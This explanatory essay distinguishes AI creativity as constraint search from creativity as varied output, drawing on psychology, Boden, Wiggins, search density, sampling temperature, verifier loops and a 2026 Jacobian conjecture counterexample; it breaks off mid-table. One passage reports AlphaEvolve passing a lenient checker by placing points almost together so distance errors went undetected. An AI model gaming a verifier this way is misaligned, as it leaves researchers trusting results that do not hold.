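# Two senses of creativity in AI: solving heavily constrained problems and producing varied outputs

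## What the two senses of creativity are

Creativity in artificial intelligence usually means a computer system's ability to produce things that are both new and useful. Today that system is most often a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. People disagree about whether these models are creative, partly because they use the same word for two abilities, succeeding at a hard search and producing varied work. One person may call a model creative because it found a proof that mathematicians had missed, while another calls the same model uncreative because its short stories all sound alike, and they can both be right.

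A person might ask a chatbot for a six-line poem with seven syllables per line, in which the first letters of the lines spell MARGOT, the letter "e" never appears, the first and last lines rhyme, and five more such conditions hold. The person might then ask for fifty metaphors for time.

The poem is hard to write but easy to check. Anyone can go down the list of ten conditions, and a short program could check most of them. The poem succeeds if and only if it meets all ten, however many drafts the chatbot discarded. One poem is enough, so it doesn't matter whether a second attempt would have looked just like it.

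The request for fifty metaphors for time is nearly the opposite case. A single metaphor is easy to write, and "time is a river" is a perfectly good one. But if thirty of the fifty are rivers, the request has failed, even though no single line is wrong. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) found that models do keep returning to rivers. A judge has to compare the metaphors with each other, because marking them one at a time would miss the repetition.

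The poem calls for creativity as search, which means finding an output that satisfies many conditions at once when very few outputs do. Each checkable condition is a constraint, and the search space is all the outputs one could try. A verifier, such as a program, a proof checker or a judge, decides whether an output passes. The difficulty of the search depends a good deal on what share of the search space meets every constraint. The metaphors call for creativity as variety, which means producing original outputs that differ from one another when many answers would be acceptable.

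### Novel and effective

Psychologists have a definition of creativity that covers both abilities. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger called it the standard definition in 2012, and *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) restates its two requirements as originality and effectiveness. A creative thing is new or unusual, and also useful or fitting. Novelty alone is not enough, because a random string of letters may be new but worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) connects this point with Immanuel Kant's remark that there can be "original nonsense".

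Creativity as search emphasizes effectiveness. The poem has to meet all ten conditions, and if they are tight and nobody has combined them before, novelty follows more or less automatically because there is no finished poem to copy. Creativity as variety emphasizes novelty and requires only a minimum of effectiveness. Each of the fifty lines must still be a metaphor about time, but once it is, a new idea matters more than a better fit.

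Philosophers are less satisfied with this definition than psychologists are. Some reject the requirement that a creative product be valuable. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, for example, hold that an elaborate torture device could be creative even if it didn't work. Paisley Livingston keeps a weaker requirement, that a creative product be an effective means to its intended end, whether that end is good or bad. Livingston's version is the one that suits tests of AI, because a list of constraints specifies what an output is for and has little to do with whether the output makes the world better.

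Other philosophers add that only an agent can create, so a beautiful new snowflake doesn't count. Franceschelli and Musolesi deal with this by separating a functionalist view of creativity, which looks at outputs, from an ontological one, which looks at the process and the person behind them. Search and variety both belong to the functionalist view, so a model's success at both would not settle the question about agents.

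### Convergent and divergent thinking

The psychologist J. P. Guilford drew a similar-looking distinction long before language models existed. His 1950 address to the American Psychological Association often marks the start of modern creativity research. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Guilford saw divergent thinking, or thinking in different directions, as central to having original ideas. He contrasted it with convergent thinking, which leads to the kind of correct solutions that intelligence tests reward. In a typical test of divergent thinking, people list as many uses for a brick as they can. In a typical test of convergent thinking, they get three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and look for the one word that goes with all of them ("cheese").

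Search roughly corresponds to convergent thinking, and variety to divergent thinking. But convergent thinking in the strict sense aims at a single correct answer, while the ten-condition poem may have thousands, scattered among far more failures. Guilford's terms also describe ways of thinking, and a hard search can need both. According to the encyclopedia, people working on a problem with a hidden solution tend to get stuck on the obvious approaches and move on only after seeing the problem differently. *Problems in the Assessment of Creativity*, a review of theories and tests, also notes Guilford's own view that creative thinking is more than divergent production.

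The encyclopedia has a closer match to the two senses, under other names. It separates creative ideation, for problems with many possible solutions, from creative problem-solving, for problems that have correct solutions but take an original approach to solve.

AI researchers have stretched Guilford's words further. *CreativityNeuro* (2026), which presents a method for making models' answers more diverse, keeps close to the psychological meaning. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, gave models programming problems and banned common techniques one after another. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, had models propose chemical structures, and Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, compared them on practical puzzles,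 research ideas and stories. The same two words cover quite different things in these works:

| Work | "Convergent" | "Divergent" |
|---|---|---|
| *CreativityNeuro* | Finding the single correct solution that ties several diverse stimuli together | Generating many diverse solutions |
| Lu and colleagues | Writing a correct program that avoids every banned technique | Using techniques absent from a collection of human solutions |
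| Tao and colleagues | Producing valid molecules with the requested properties | Producing molecules that are absent from reference data, free of duplicates and structurally unlike one another |
| Tan and colleagues | Fulfilling the task in the eyes of a panel of AI judges | Spreading possible next steps over many different meanings |

Tan and colleagues count a story towards convergent creativity if it gets from a given opening to a given last sentence and is coherent, realistic and complete. This is reasonable to measure, but a great many stories would pass, so whether a high "convergent" score shows that a model can find a rare answer depends on the task.

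### New to the world, unusual for the model, different from each other

The "divergent" column hides a second confusion, over what an original answer is supposed to differ from.

The philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before, and psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it. Newton's calculus was P-creative even if Leibniz developed it first. Lu and colleagues looked for H-creativity by comparing each program with 30 human solutions to the same problem. This is only a partial check, since a technique missing from those 30 solutions may well appear in others.

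An answer can also be unusual for this model, meaning that the model rarely produces it. This resembles Boden's P-creativity, but P-creativity depends on whether the creator has had the idea before, whereas rarity depends on how often the idea comes up when someone repeats the request. Finally, a set of answers can be varied, which is a property of the whole set rather than of any single answer.

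An output can be new to the world without being unusual for the model or adding variety to a set of outputs. Suppose a model answers every request for a metaphor about time with the same striking line, one that no human has ever written. The line is new to the world, but it is the model's most typical output, and fifty copies of it have no variety. Another model might return fifty different clichés, which are varied but not new. A third might, once in a thousand tries, reproduce a century-old line from an obscure poet, which is unusual for that model but not new to the world.

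Tao and colleagues make finer distinctions by scoring novelty (whether a molecule is absent from the reference data), uniqueness (whether it duplicates another in the batch) and diversity (how different the structures in the batch are on average). A batch with no duplicates can still consist of small variations on one molecule. In their experiments on general chemical properties and on how the body absorbs a drug, the three scores were strongly correlated (0.86 to 0.96), so one may stand in for another in some settings, but not necessarily in others.

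### Where a model's answers come from

A language model is, in mathematical terms, a probability distribution over texts. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

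The software produces an answer by drawing one token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Because each answer is a sample, the same request can give a different answer next time.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random these draws are. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the only candidates after "Time is a" are "river" at 60%, "thief" at 30% and "loom" at 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves these numbers unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. A higher temperature therefore makes "loom" more likely, but it never changes the order of the candidates.

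A higher temperature also makes words that make no sense more likely. Cohere's *Temperature*, a guide from a company that sells language models, recommends low values for tasks with a "correct" answer and warns that high values make outputs less grounded as well as more creative.

Users can no longer set the temperature on several recent commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to leave temperature out of their requests, and a developer thread titled *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message from one of OpenAI's smaller models from August 2025, which accepts only the default value of 1. Findings about temperature still describe how sampling works, but they often don't help someone who wants fifty better metaphors from one of these models.

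Post-training acts on the distribution itself. Developers begin with a base model, which they have trained only to predict text. They then turn it into an assistant with further training that rewards certain answers, for instance ones that people prefer or ones that a checker finds correct. Rewarded kinds of answer become more probable and others less so. If post-training happened to push "river" up to 95%, with 4% left for "thief" and 1% for "loom", then even a temperature of 2 would still give "river" about 76% of the time. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

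Search and variety require different properties of the model's output distribution. Search can find the poem if the model gives some probability to a text that meets all ten conditions, there is time to draw many samples, and a verifier can pick out the good one. The fifty metaphors require probability spread over many acceptable answers, because each good sample supplies only one of them.

### When variety is a fault

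*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) argues that whether variation in a model's answers is good or bad depends on what the task is for. In factual questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", variation is a sign of error. In brainstorming and creative writing, people want variation, and a lack of it is a failure. Safety rules require consistency, because a model that refuses a dangerous request nine times out of ten still complies once.

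Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types, and their examples show that a small change in wording can matter. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many, so a model that always names the same one is accurate but repetitive. The answer to "How many divisors does 196 have?" should stay the same, but different ways of reaching it could be useful. A riddle or an idea for a Mother's Day gift can vary almost without limit.

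The same measurement can mean different things on different tasks. Semantic entropy measures how evenly a model's answers are spread over different meanings. Researchers first used it to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, because a model that gives many conflicting answers to a factual question is probably making them up. Tan and colleagues applied it to open-ended tasks, where they interpreted a high value as a sign of creative breadth.

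Dhingra distinguishes variety across repeated answers from variety within a single answer, and reports that current models tend to gather several perspectives into one answer at the expense of differences between answers. A person who asks once for fifty metaphors might be happy with the result. But if a thousand people ask and all receive much the same fifty, the thousand lists together contain only about fifty ideas, even though each list may look varied to the person reading it.

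## Creativity as a search problem

The idea that creative thinking is a kind of search is almost as old as AI. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, argued that creative thinking is ordinary problem solving applied to new and difficult problems, and that it needs no special faculty. Their argument appeared in *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (Newell and Simon, 1959), a RAND Corporation report, and then in 1962 as a book chapter by all three.

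Liu (1996), a design researcher, lists four conditions for calling problem solving creative. The product is new and valuable, either to the thinker or to the wider culture. The thinking is unconventional. It takes strong motivation and persistence. The problem is ill-defined at the start, so part of the work is defining it.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, compared finding a proof to searching a maze. A mathematician starts from axioms and known theorems, transforms them in permitted ways, and checks whether the new expressions seem closer to the goal. The mathematician puts more effort into promising paths and abandons the rest. This trial and error is selective because each attempt gives some information about where to go next and because people remember what worked on similar problems. Simon and his colleagues built programs that used this kind of selective search. Logic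 Theorist looked for proofs of theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and BACON recovered Kepler's third law and Ohm's law from data.

According to Liu, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi objected that the critical part of creativity is finding a problem, whereas these programs got their problem, data and rules of thumb from a programmer, help that Newton did not have with gravitation.

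Simon thought that scientists also search for problems, and *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (Simon, 1987) uses his own career as an example. As a student in 1935, he studied how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between playground maintenance and activity leaders. Economics had taught him that officials should split the money so that the next dollar would do equal good in either place. Nobody was doing this, and he couldn't see how anyone could. He spent the next 52 years working on how people decide when they can't calculate the best option.

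The story shows that work on one problem can turn up another. It is less clear that "search" explains much about how this happens. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wrote in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* that a theory of problem solving should predict how a solver will perform on specified tasks. The search theory predicts very little if every change of mind counts as a move through some space of problems. It works best when there is a way to verify a result. A program that looks for proofs can check whether it has found one, but nobody in 1935 had a test for whether Simon's question was worth pursuing for 52 years.

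### Spaces, rules and methods

Creative people search through what Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, calls a conceptual space, meaning a style of thinking with its own rules, such as a style of music or a theory of molecules. She describes three ways to get a new idea. Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when Macbeth describes sleep as knitting up a torn sleeve. Exploration follows the rules of a space to find ideas nobody has had. Transformation changes the rules themselves. For example, Friedrich von Kekulé had to change the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene was a ring.

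In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden compares exploration to turning off the motorway onto a small road already on the map, and transformation to re-routing the motorway.

Boden thought in 2009 that combination would be the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for computers. A computer can easily pair up ideas, but nearly all the pairs are worthless. One program, JAPE, made punning riddles from a network of more than 30,000 linked words ("What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer."), and even for these it needed strict rules about sound, spelling and meaning. No system of the time had anything like an adult's stock of associations. Language models have since learned a great many of them from text, but a person or another program still has to separate the good combinations from the bad.

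Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, turned Boden's picture into a formal model of search. It has four main parts, which also fit the six-line MARGOT poem with its ten conditions:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the case of the poem |
|---|---|---|
| U | The universe of everything possible | Every string of text |
| R | Rules for what counts as the kind of thing wanted | The ten conditions |
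| T | The method for moving from one candidate to the next | The writer's drafting habits, or the model's way of producing text |
| E | The standard for judging value | Whether the poem is any good as a poem |

Boden did not distinguish R from T. Wiggins separates them because two people can work under the same rules with very different methods. An expert organist can harmonize a hymn tune in the style of Bach at first sight, while a beginner struggles with the same rules.

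The separation also helps to diagnose failure. There may be nothing in the universe that is valuable by the chosen standard, which Wiggins calls hopeless uninspiration. Valuable things may exist but the rules exclude them, as the rule about carbon chains excluded the benzene ring. Or the rules may allow a valuable answer that the searcher's method never reaches, which is the only case where a better method would help.

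The nine-dot puzzle shows how a search can miss a permitted answer. The task is to cross all nine dots of a square grid with four straight lines, without lifting the pencil. Young (2022), in *Human Problem Solving*, a summary of Newell and Simon's book of that name, points out that the hard part is finding the right space to search. The lines have to extend outside the square. The instructions don't forbid this, but anyone who considers only lines inside the square will never solve the puzzle.

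Wiggins concluded that transformation is also a search, but among sets of rules instead of among poems or molecules. Boden disagreed, because only transformation alters the rules of the space. She also conceded that the boundary is blurry, since even a trivial rule change makes something new possible. Wiggins seems right that the distinction is a poor guide to an idea's value. A rule change might allow only one dull new item, while an idea within the old rules might be so hard to find that everyone else has missed it.

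### How rare the good answers are

Wiggins's framework doesn't say how long a search will take. Ventura and Brown, in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, put a number on this in 2024. Let B be the set of all possible outputs and G the set of good ones. The density of good outputs is

d = |G| / |B|

where the bars mean "the number of items in". This is the solution density, the share of the search space that meets every constraint.

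A small example is the search for three-letter English words. There are 26³ = 17,576 strings of three letters, and 1,340 of them are in the Scrabble dictionary, so the fraction that are words, d, is about 0.076. A randomly chosen string is therefore a word 7.6% of the time. The chance of failing h times in a row is 0.924 to the power h, which falls below 10% by the thirtieth try. Searching alphabetically from "aaa" works even better, because the eighth string, "aah", is a word.

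For whole books, Ventura and Brown use the library in Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", which holds every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page and 80 characters to a line. With 29 symbols, that makes 29 to the power 1,312,000 books, a number with almost two million digits. They require only that a book consist of English words, in any order. About one in a thousand five-letter strings is a word, so a sentence of 20 words has a density of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and a book of 10,933 such sentences has a density of about 10⁻⁶⁵⁵⁹⁸⁰. The estimate is rough, since it treats every word as five letters long, but no plausible correction would make random typing a practical way to find such a book, let alone one worth reading.

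Density determines how long a blind search takes, but few searches are blind. When a searcher favors some outputs over others, the search time depends on h, the total probability that the searcher gives to the good ones. A search by repeated independent tries takes 1/h tries on average to find a good output. For the monkey, h equals d. For an English speaker or a language model, h can be enormously higher, even though the library contains the same books.

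### Why conditions are harder together

Suppose there are ten conditions, and a random try meets each one with a probability of one in ten, independently of the others. The density of outputs that meet all ten is

(1/10)¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰

so a blind search needs ten billion tries on average. Now suppose that the searcher can work on one condition at a time, can see when it is met, and can then leave it alone. Each condition takes about ten tries, and the whole job takes about 100.

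Simon had made the same point in 1962 with the example of a safe. Its lock has ten dials with 100 settings each, which gives 100¹⁰ combinations, and a burglar would on average have to try half of them, or fifty billion billion. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one by one, in about 10 × 50 = 500 tries. The search is shorter, even though the number of correct combinations is the same, because the clicks show partial progress and a dial, once set, stays right.

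A writer can check each of the poem's conditions separately, but fixing one can break another. Removing "the" from the second line to get rid of an "e" may leave the line a syllable short. The word that fills the gap may contain another "e", and changing the last word of the poem may ruin the rhyme with the first line.

Most real problems fall somewhere between the faulty safe and the sound one. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts affect each other only weakly, so that one can study each part more or less alone. How much this helps depends on the size of the parts. Taking the same ten conditions, suppose that some of them come in groups, and that the searcher has to meet all the conditions in a group with a single try:

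| How the ten conditions are linked | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 100 |
| In five pairs | 500 |
| In two groups of five | 200,000 |
| All together | 10,000,000,000 |

Suppose a poem meets nine of its ten conditions, and the writer makes a change that fixes the tenth. If the change has an independent one-in-ten chance of breaking each of the other nine, all nine still hold 39% of the time, and the writer will probably finish soon. If the chance is one in two, all nine hold only about once in 500 times, and most changes break more conditions than they fix.

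These calculations assume that the conditions are independent, but they often aren't. Meeting one condition can make another easier to meet, or rule it out. No poem can avoid the letter "e" and also contain the word "time", so those two conditions alone reduce the density to zero. The number of conditions is therefore a poor guide to how hard the search is.

### Sudoku and other routine searches

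Sudoku is an awkward case for the view that creativity is just satisfying many constraints, because solving a Sudoku is an everyday pastime that few people would call creative. Each row, column and three-by-three box must contain every digit from 1 to 9, which makes 27 overlapping constraints. If the puzzle gives 30 digits, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁸ ways to fill the 51 empty squares, and only one is right. The completed grid may even be one that nobody has written down before.

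The constraints in a Sudoku puzzle make it easier to solve. A 7 in one corner rules out every other 7 in its row, column and box, so the possibilities shrink quickly. Although solutions are a tiny fraction of the possible grids, a simple program can reliably find one by trying digits and backing up whenever it reaches a contradiction.

Ventura and Brown write that when density is very low, creativity becomes critical, or at least any strategy that succeeds will look creative. This claim is too broad, as Sudoku and their own examples show. Checkers has around 5 × 10²⁰ positions, yet the program Chinook has solved it, proving that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Ventura and Brown accept that a computer therefore can't be creative at winning or drawing, though a human player, who can't follow Chinook's solution, might still be.

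So creativity requires both low density and a searcher who lacks a routine way to the answer. Newell, Shaw and Simon made roughly this point when they asked for unconventional thinking and a problem that is ill-defined at the start. A Sudoku puzzle offers neither. Whoever first worked out a good method for such puzzles may well have been creative, but the millions who learned it afterwards were not, although their finished grids look the same. Liu recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky joking that the outcome looks creative until we watch how the person got there. There is some truth in this, but rather than conclude that creativity is an illusion, we can ask what methods the searcher already had.

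### Getting around blind search

When blind search is hopeless and no routine method is available, a solver needs some way to make the search manageable. The most familiar is a heuristic, a rule of thumb about which paths look promising. Simon's clicks are an ideal heuristic, and a mathematician's feeling that an expression is "getting simpler" is a less reliable one.

Representing the problem differently can reduce the search even more. Suppose that the monkeys in Borges's library type whole English words instead of letters. Every book they produce then consists of English words, so the density for that requirement rises from 10⁻⁶⁵⁵⁹⁸⁰ to 1 before the search begins. This doesn't ensure grammar or a plot, and Ventura and Brown note that the space of books made from words is still far too large to go through.

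Ventura and Brown propose searching for programs that produce good outputs, rather than for the outputs themselves. They want the programs to be short, because there are far fewer short programs than long books. They also want them to take a long time to run, because they think interesting objects tend to be those that a short program can produce only with a lot of computation. This view builds on earlier papers that Brown wrote with a colleague. A short program can quickly print a million zeros, but the result is trivial. A million coin flips are random, and printing them needs a program about as long as the list of flips. A list of the best move in every checkers position falls between these extremes. A short program could in principle compute it by playing out every possible game, but this would take a very long time.

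The proposal is appealing, partly because a good program can keep producing good outputs. But it removes only part of the difficulty, because someone still has to find the program, and the space of programs has its own good and bad regions. No general procedure can decide whether a program is the shortest one for its output, so the measure of interest that Ventura and Brown prefer is undecidable. In practice, the search would need a cruder test of whether the outputs are good.

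### Is language modelling a dead end?

Ventura and Brown go much further, calling language modelling a likely "creative dead-end" that "will itself never produce creative output". They argue that the training data already exist, so by definition they aren't creative. They also argue that training produces a smooth internal space in which any point between known examples is a blend of them, so the model can only recombine what it has seen.

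Neither reason is strong. A model learns from existing texts, but it also gives some probability to texts that nobody has written, which is how it can answer a new question. Whether any of those texts are valuable is a separate matter, and we can't tell from the age of the training data. As for blending, a blend in the model's internal space need not be a blend of two existing texts in any ordinary sense. Even if it were, it could still be creative. Shakespeare's line about sleep blends two everyday ideas, and Boden would call such a blend combination, one of her three kinds of creativity.

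Ventura and Brown's density argument gives a reason to expect more from language models. Random typing fails because nearly all its attempts are gibberish. A language model wastes far fewer attempts, and with a verifier to reject the failures, it becomes one part of a search. By July 2026 such a model, Fable, had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, and AI systems produced other mathematical results that autumn. These results are new and valuable by any ordinary standard, so the prediction was wrong about systems built on language models.

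A narrower version of the claim is still defensible. Recent models have also had post-training, so someone could still argue that prediction alone would never have produced the counterexample, and that the creative part was the search built on top of it. That would fit Ventura and Brown's view that creativity belongs to the search algorithm, but it would make language modelling a component of a creative system rather than a dead end.

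### Do constraints make people more original?

Many artists say that constraints, described so far as obstacles, help them to have ideas, and psychologists have found some evidence for this.

Stokes, a psychologist at Barnard College who trained as a painter, explains creativity in terms of search. Someone who has solved a problem before knows a path to a solution. A constraint on materials or skills blocks some steps on that path, so the person has to substitute others, and the well-defined problem becomes ill-defined again. Barnard lists papers in which Stokes applies ideas about constraints to painters such as Claude Monet, Paul Klee and Chuck Close. Their careers illustrate the idea well but are a weak test of it, because such papers leave out painters who gave up under similar restrictions.

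In *The Green Eggs and Ham Hypothesis* (Haught-Tromp, 2016), people wrote two-line rhymes for special occasions, sometimes with a noun that they had to include. The rhymes were more creative with this constraint than without it. The same was true in a second experiment, where people came up with the nouns themselves before having to use them. The hypothesis is named after the book Dr. Seuss wrote when his publisher challenged him to write a children's book with no more than 50 different words. Pacific Standard's *Constraints Can Be a Catalyst for Creativity* reports that one of the studies involved 64 undergraduates, and that those who began with the constraint kept writing more imaginative rhymes after it was removed.

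Earlier experiments by the same psychologist are harder to interpret. Haught and Johnson-Laird, in *Creativity and Constraints*, asked people to make up sentences about things shown as either line drawings or nouns. Judges rated the sentences based on drawings as more creative, and those sentences also scored higher on Claude Shannon's measure of information, which gives higher scores to less predictable content. Haught (2015), in *The Role of Constraints in Creative Sentence Production*, gives the same explanation as the earlier report: creativity depends on constraints, and a drawing constrains more than a noun because it shows more about the thing. But a drawing also gives people more to write about, which could have made their sentences more creative even if it didn't constrain them.

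Removing options can make people more original, probably because they don't consider all the options equally. They start with the most familiar ones, and a constraint can take those away. The same effect appears in the imaginary model from the previous section, which completes "Time is a" with "river" 60% of the time, "thief" 30% and "loom" 10%. Banning "river" leaves fewer acceptable answers, but it raises the probability of "thief" to 75% and that of "loom", the most unusual answer, to 25%.

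Whether a constraint helps should then depend on which answers it removes. Kaufman, in *Does Creativity Require Constraints*, a discussion of Stokes's book, notes that constraints can prevent creativity as well as promote it. He also reports that when people imagine alien creatures, most start from a particular example they know, and even science fiction writers tend to give their aliens legs, eyes and two matching sides. Adding the requirement that the aliens be intelligent and capable of space travel makes people rely on familiar examples even more, presumably because it brings human beings to mind.

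The rhyme experiments also test a different kind of constraint from the ones in the poem. Requiring a given noun made the rhymes more original, but many two-line rhymes can include that noun, so the search stayed easy. The experiments are therefore no evidence that people get better at finding rare answers when there are many conditions to meet. *Integrated Constraints in Creativity* (Tromp, 2023), a later theory from the researcher who ran the rhyme experiments, allows for this difference by distinguishing several types of constraint and linking creative results to how well people use them.

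## How AI systems find answers that meet many conditions

An AI system that looks for a proof or a rare mathematical object usually works in a loop. It proposes a candidate, checks it against the constraints, and uses the result to make a better proposal. Logic Theorist worked roughly like this in the 1950s, and today a language model makes the proposals. The loop comes in three main forms, which differ in what checks the candidates and in how much the system can learn from a failure.

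### Many attempts and a filter

The simplest form involves almost no revising. A program sends the same problem to a model thousands of times, runs every answer through a verifier, and keeps whatever passes. If each attempt has a probability h of being right, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right is

1 − (1 − h)ᵏ

which researchers call pass@k. When h is one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts succeed 63% of the time and 3,000 attempts succeed 95% of the time.

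This method fails if h is so small that making enough attempts is impractical. It also fails if the verifier is too lenient, and the verifier must be stricter when right answers are rarer. Suppose one answer in a million is right, and the verifier passes every right answer and one in a thousand wrong answers. Out of a billion attempts, about 1,000 right answers and about a million wrong ones pass. So 99.9% of the accepted answers are wrong, and running the model for longer doesn't improve the proportion.

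The same verifier would be good enough for an easy task. If half of all answers were right, only about one accepted answer in a thousand would be wrong. A syllable counter that miscounts a few unusual words is good enough for checking ordinary verse, but in a long search for the ten-condition poem, many of the poems that seem to succeed could be ones whose syllables it miscounted.

### Long reasoning in one attempt

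A model can also run the loop inside a single answer. Recent models reason at length before they answer, and in that reasoning they may try an approach, test it on a small case, run into a contradiction and go back. A failed idea stays in the text and affects what the model tries next, so the model can use partial progress that would be lost if it started each attempt from nothing.

The user supplies a problem and a token limit, and gets back one answer, often with an argument for it. The model usually has to check its own work along the way, which is the weak point. If an argument has 200 steps and each is right 99% of the time, the whole argument is free of errors only 13% of the time. If the model catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, this rises to 82%. But rechecking helps much less if the model overlooks the kind of mistake it tends to make.

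Mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly, using proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle. These programs accept a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. But they don't check whether the statement typed in is the one intended, so if a definition is slightly wrong, a valid proof may establish a different theorem.

### Evolving programs

In the third form, the system looks for a program that produces good answers, much as Ventura and Brown recommend. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, is an early example. A person supplied a problem, a program with one function to improve, and an evaluator that ran the program and scored the result. The system gave the language model a few of the best versions so far, and the model wrote a new one. The evaluator scored it, the system stored it if it worked, and the cycle repeated. One problem was to choose as many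 points as possible from a grid with three positions along each axis, with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, compared with 496 in the best earlier answer.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, can rewrite whole programs instead of one short function. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. OpenEvolve and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, two open-source successors from the same year, work similarly, and ShinkaEvolve was designed to need fewer attempts.

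These systems need a score that can rise before the problem is solved. If every failed attempt scores zero, the loop has no partial progress to build on and only filters attempts. A rising score can also mislead. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) describes the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley's view that ambitious goals are deceptive because the steps that lead to them often look nothing like the goal. A search that kept only the highest-scoring candidates would discard those steps. FunSearch kept several separate populations of programs to make the whole search less likely to get stuck on one idea.

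A weak verifier does more damage in this kind of search than in simple filtering, because each round builds on the answers that scored well in the last one, including any that were scored wrongly. Terence Tao and three colleagues encountered this problem when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025. One problem asked for an arrangement of points in which certain distances were equal, and their checker accepted distances that agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same spot, so the differences between the distances were too small for the checker to detect.

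*Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, a problem from the research organization Epoch AI, requires an equation of a certain type with at least 30 independent solutions whose coordinates are fractions. The solver submits five whole numbers, which define the equation, and the x-coordinates of 30 solutions. The verifier calculates each y-coordinate and rejects the submission if any is not a fraction. It does not accept decimal approximations, so a nearly correct answer gets no credit.

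### The Jacobian conjecture

A result from July 2026 shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it. A polynomial map takes in several numbers and returns the same number of outputs, each calculated from the inputs by addition and multiplication alone. The map is invertible if the outputs always determine the inputs. Its Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches space near a given point. If the determinant is not zero there, the map is invertible in a small neighborhood of that point.

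The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to a 1939 paper by Ott-Heinrich Keller, was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is invertible and its inverse is also a polynomial map. This is easy to see with one variable, because the determinant is then the slope, and a polynomial with a constant non-zero slope is a straight line that never takes the same value twice.

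The conjecture is false for three variables. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on July 20, 2026. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Its three outputs are

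F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can check that two different inputs give the same output. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y is zero, so F₁ = −1/4, F₂ = 0 and F₃ = 0.

At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy = −1/2 and 4 + 3xy = −1/2. Then

F₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

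F₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Both points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), as does a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), so nobody can tell from that output which input it came from.

The last step is to show that the determinant is constant, and it equals −2 everywhere. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) calls this a "tedious but simple calculus exercise". Ramos and colleagues checked it in Isabelle. They also proved that the expressions in their determinant are the map's partial derivatives, which rules out the possibility that they had checked the determinant of the wrong expressions. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample for every number of variables above three. The two-variable case is still open.

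### How much had to cancel

The map has degree seven because its highest-degree term, x³y³z, is a product of seven factors. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, uses this to estimate how unlikely the map looks. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so a map made of three of them has 360. Its determinant can have degree as high as 18, which gives it up to 1,330 coefficients. All of these except the constant must be zero, which makes 1,329 conditions.

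The map's 360 coefficients must satisfy 1,329 conditions. Allowing only the values −1, 0 and 1 for each coefficient would already give about 10¹⁷² maps, and Alpöge's would not be among them because it contains the term 12xy². Tao concludes that brute force was highly unlikely to find the map.

The number of conditions is a poor guide to difficulty here too, because the map turns out to have a good deal of structure. If we multiply x by some number, divide y by the same number, and divide z by its square, then each output is also just multiplied or divided by a power of that number. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, show that this symmetry and two simple conditions on the terms are enough to explain which terms occur. There are only 16 of them. The same symmetry restricts the determinant, and the size of the problem changes completely:

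| What the searcher already knows | Coefficients to choose | Conditions to meet |
|---|---|---|
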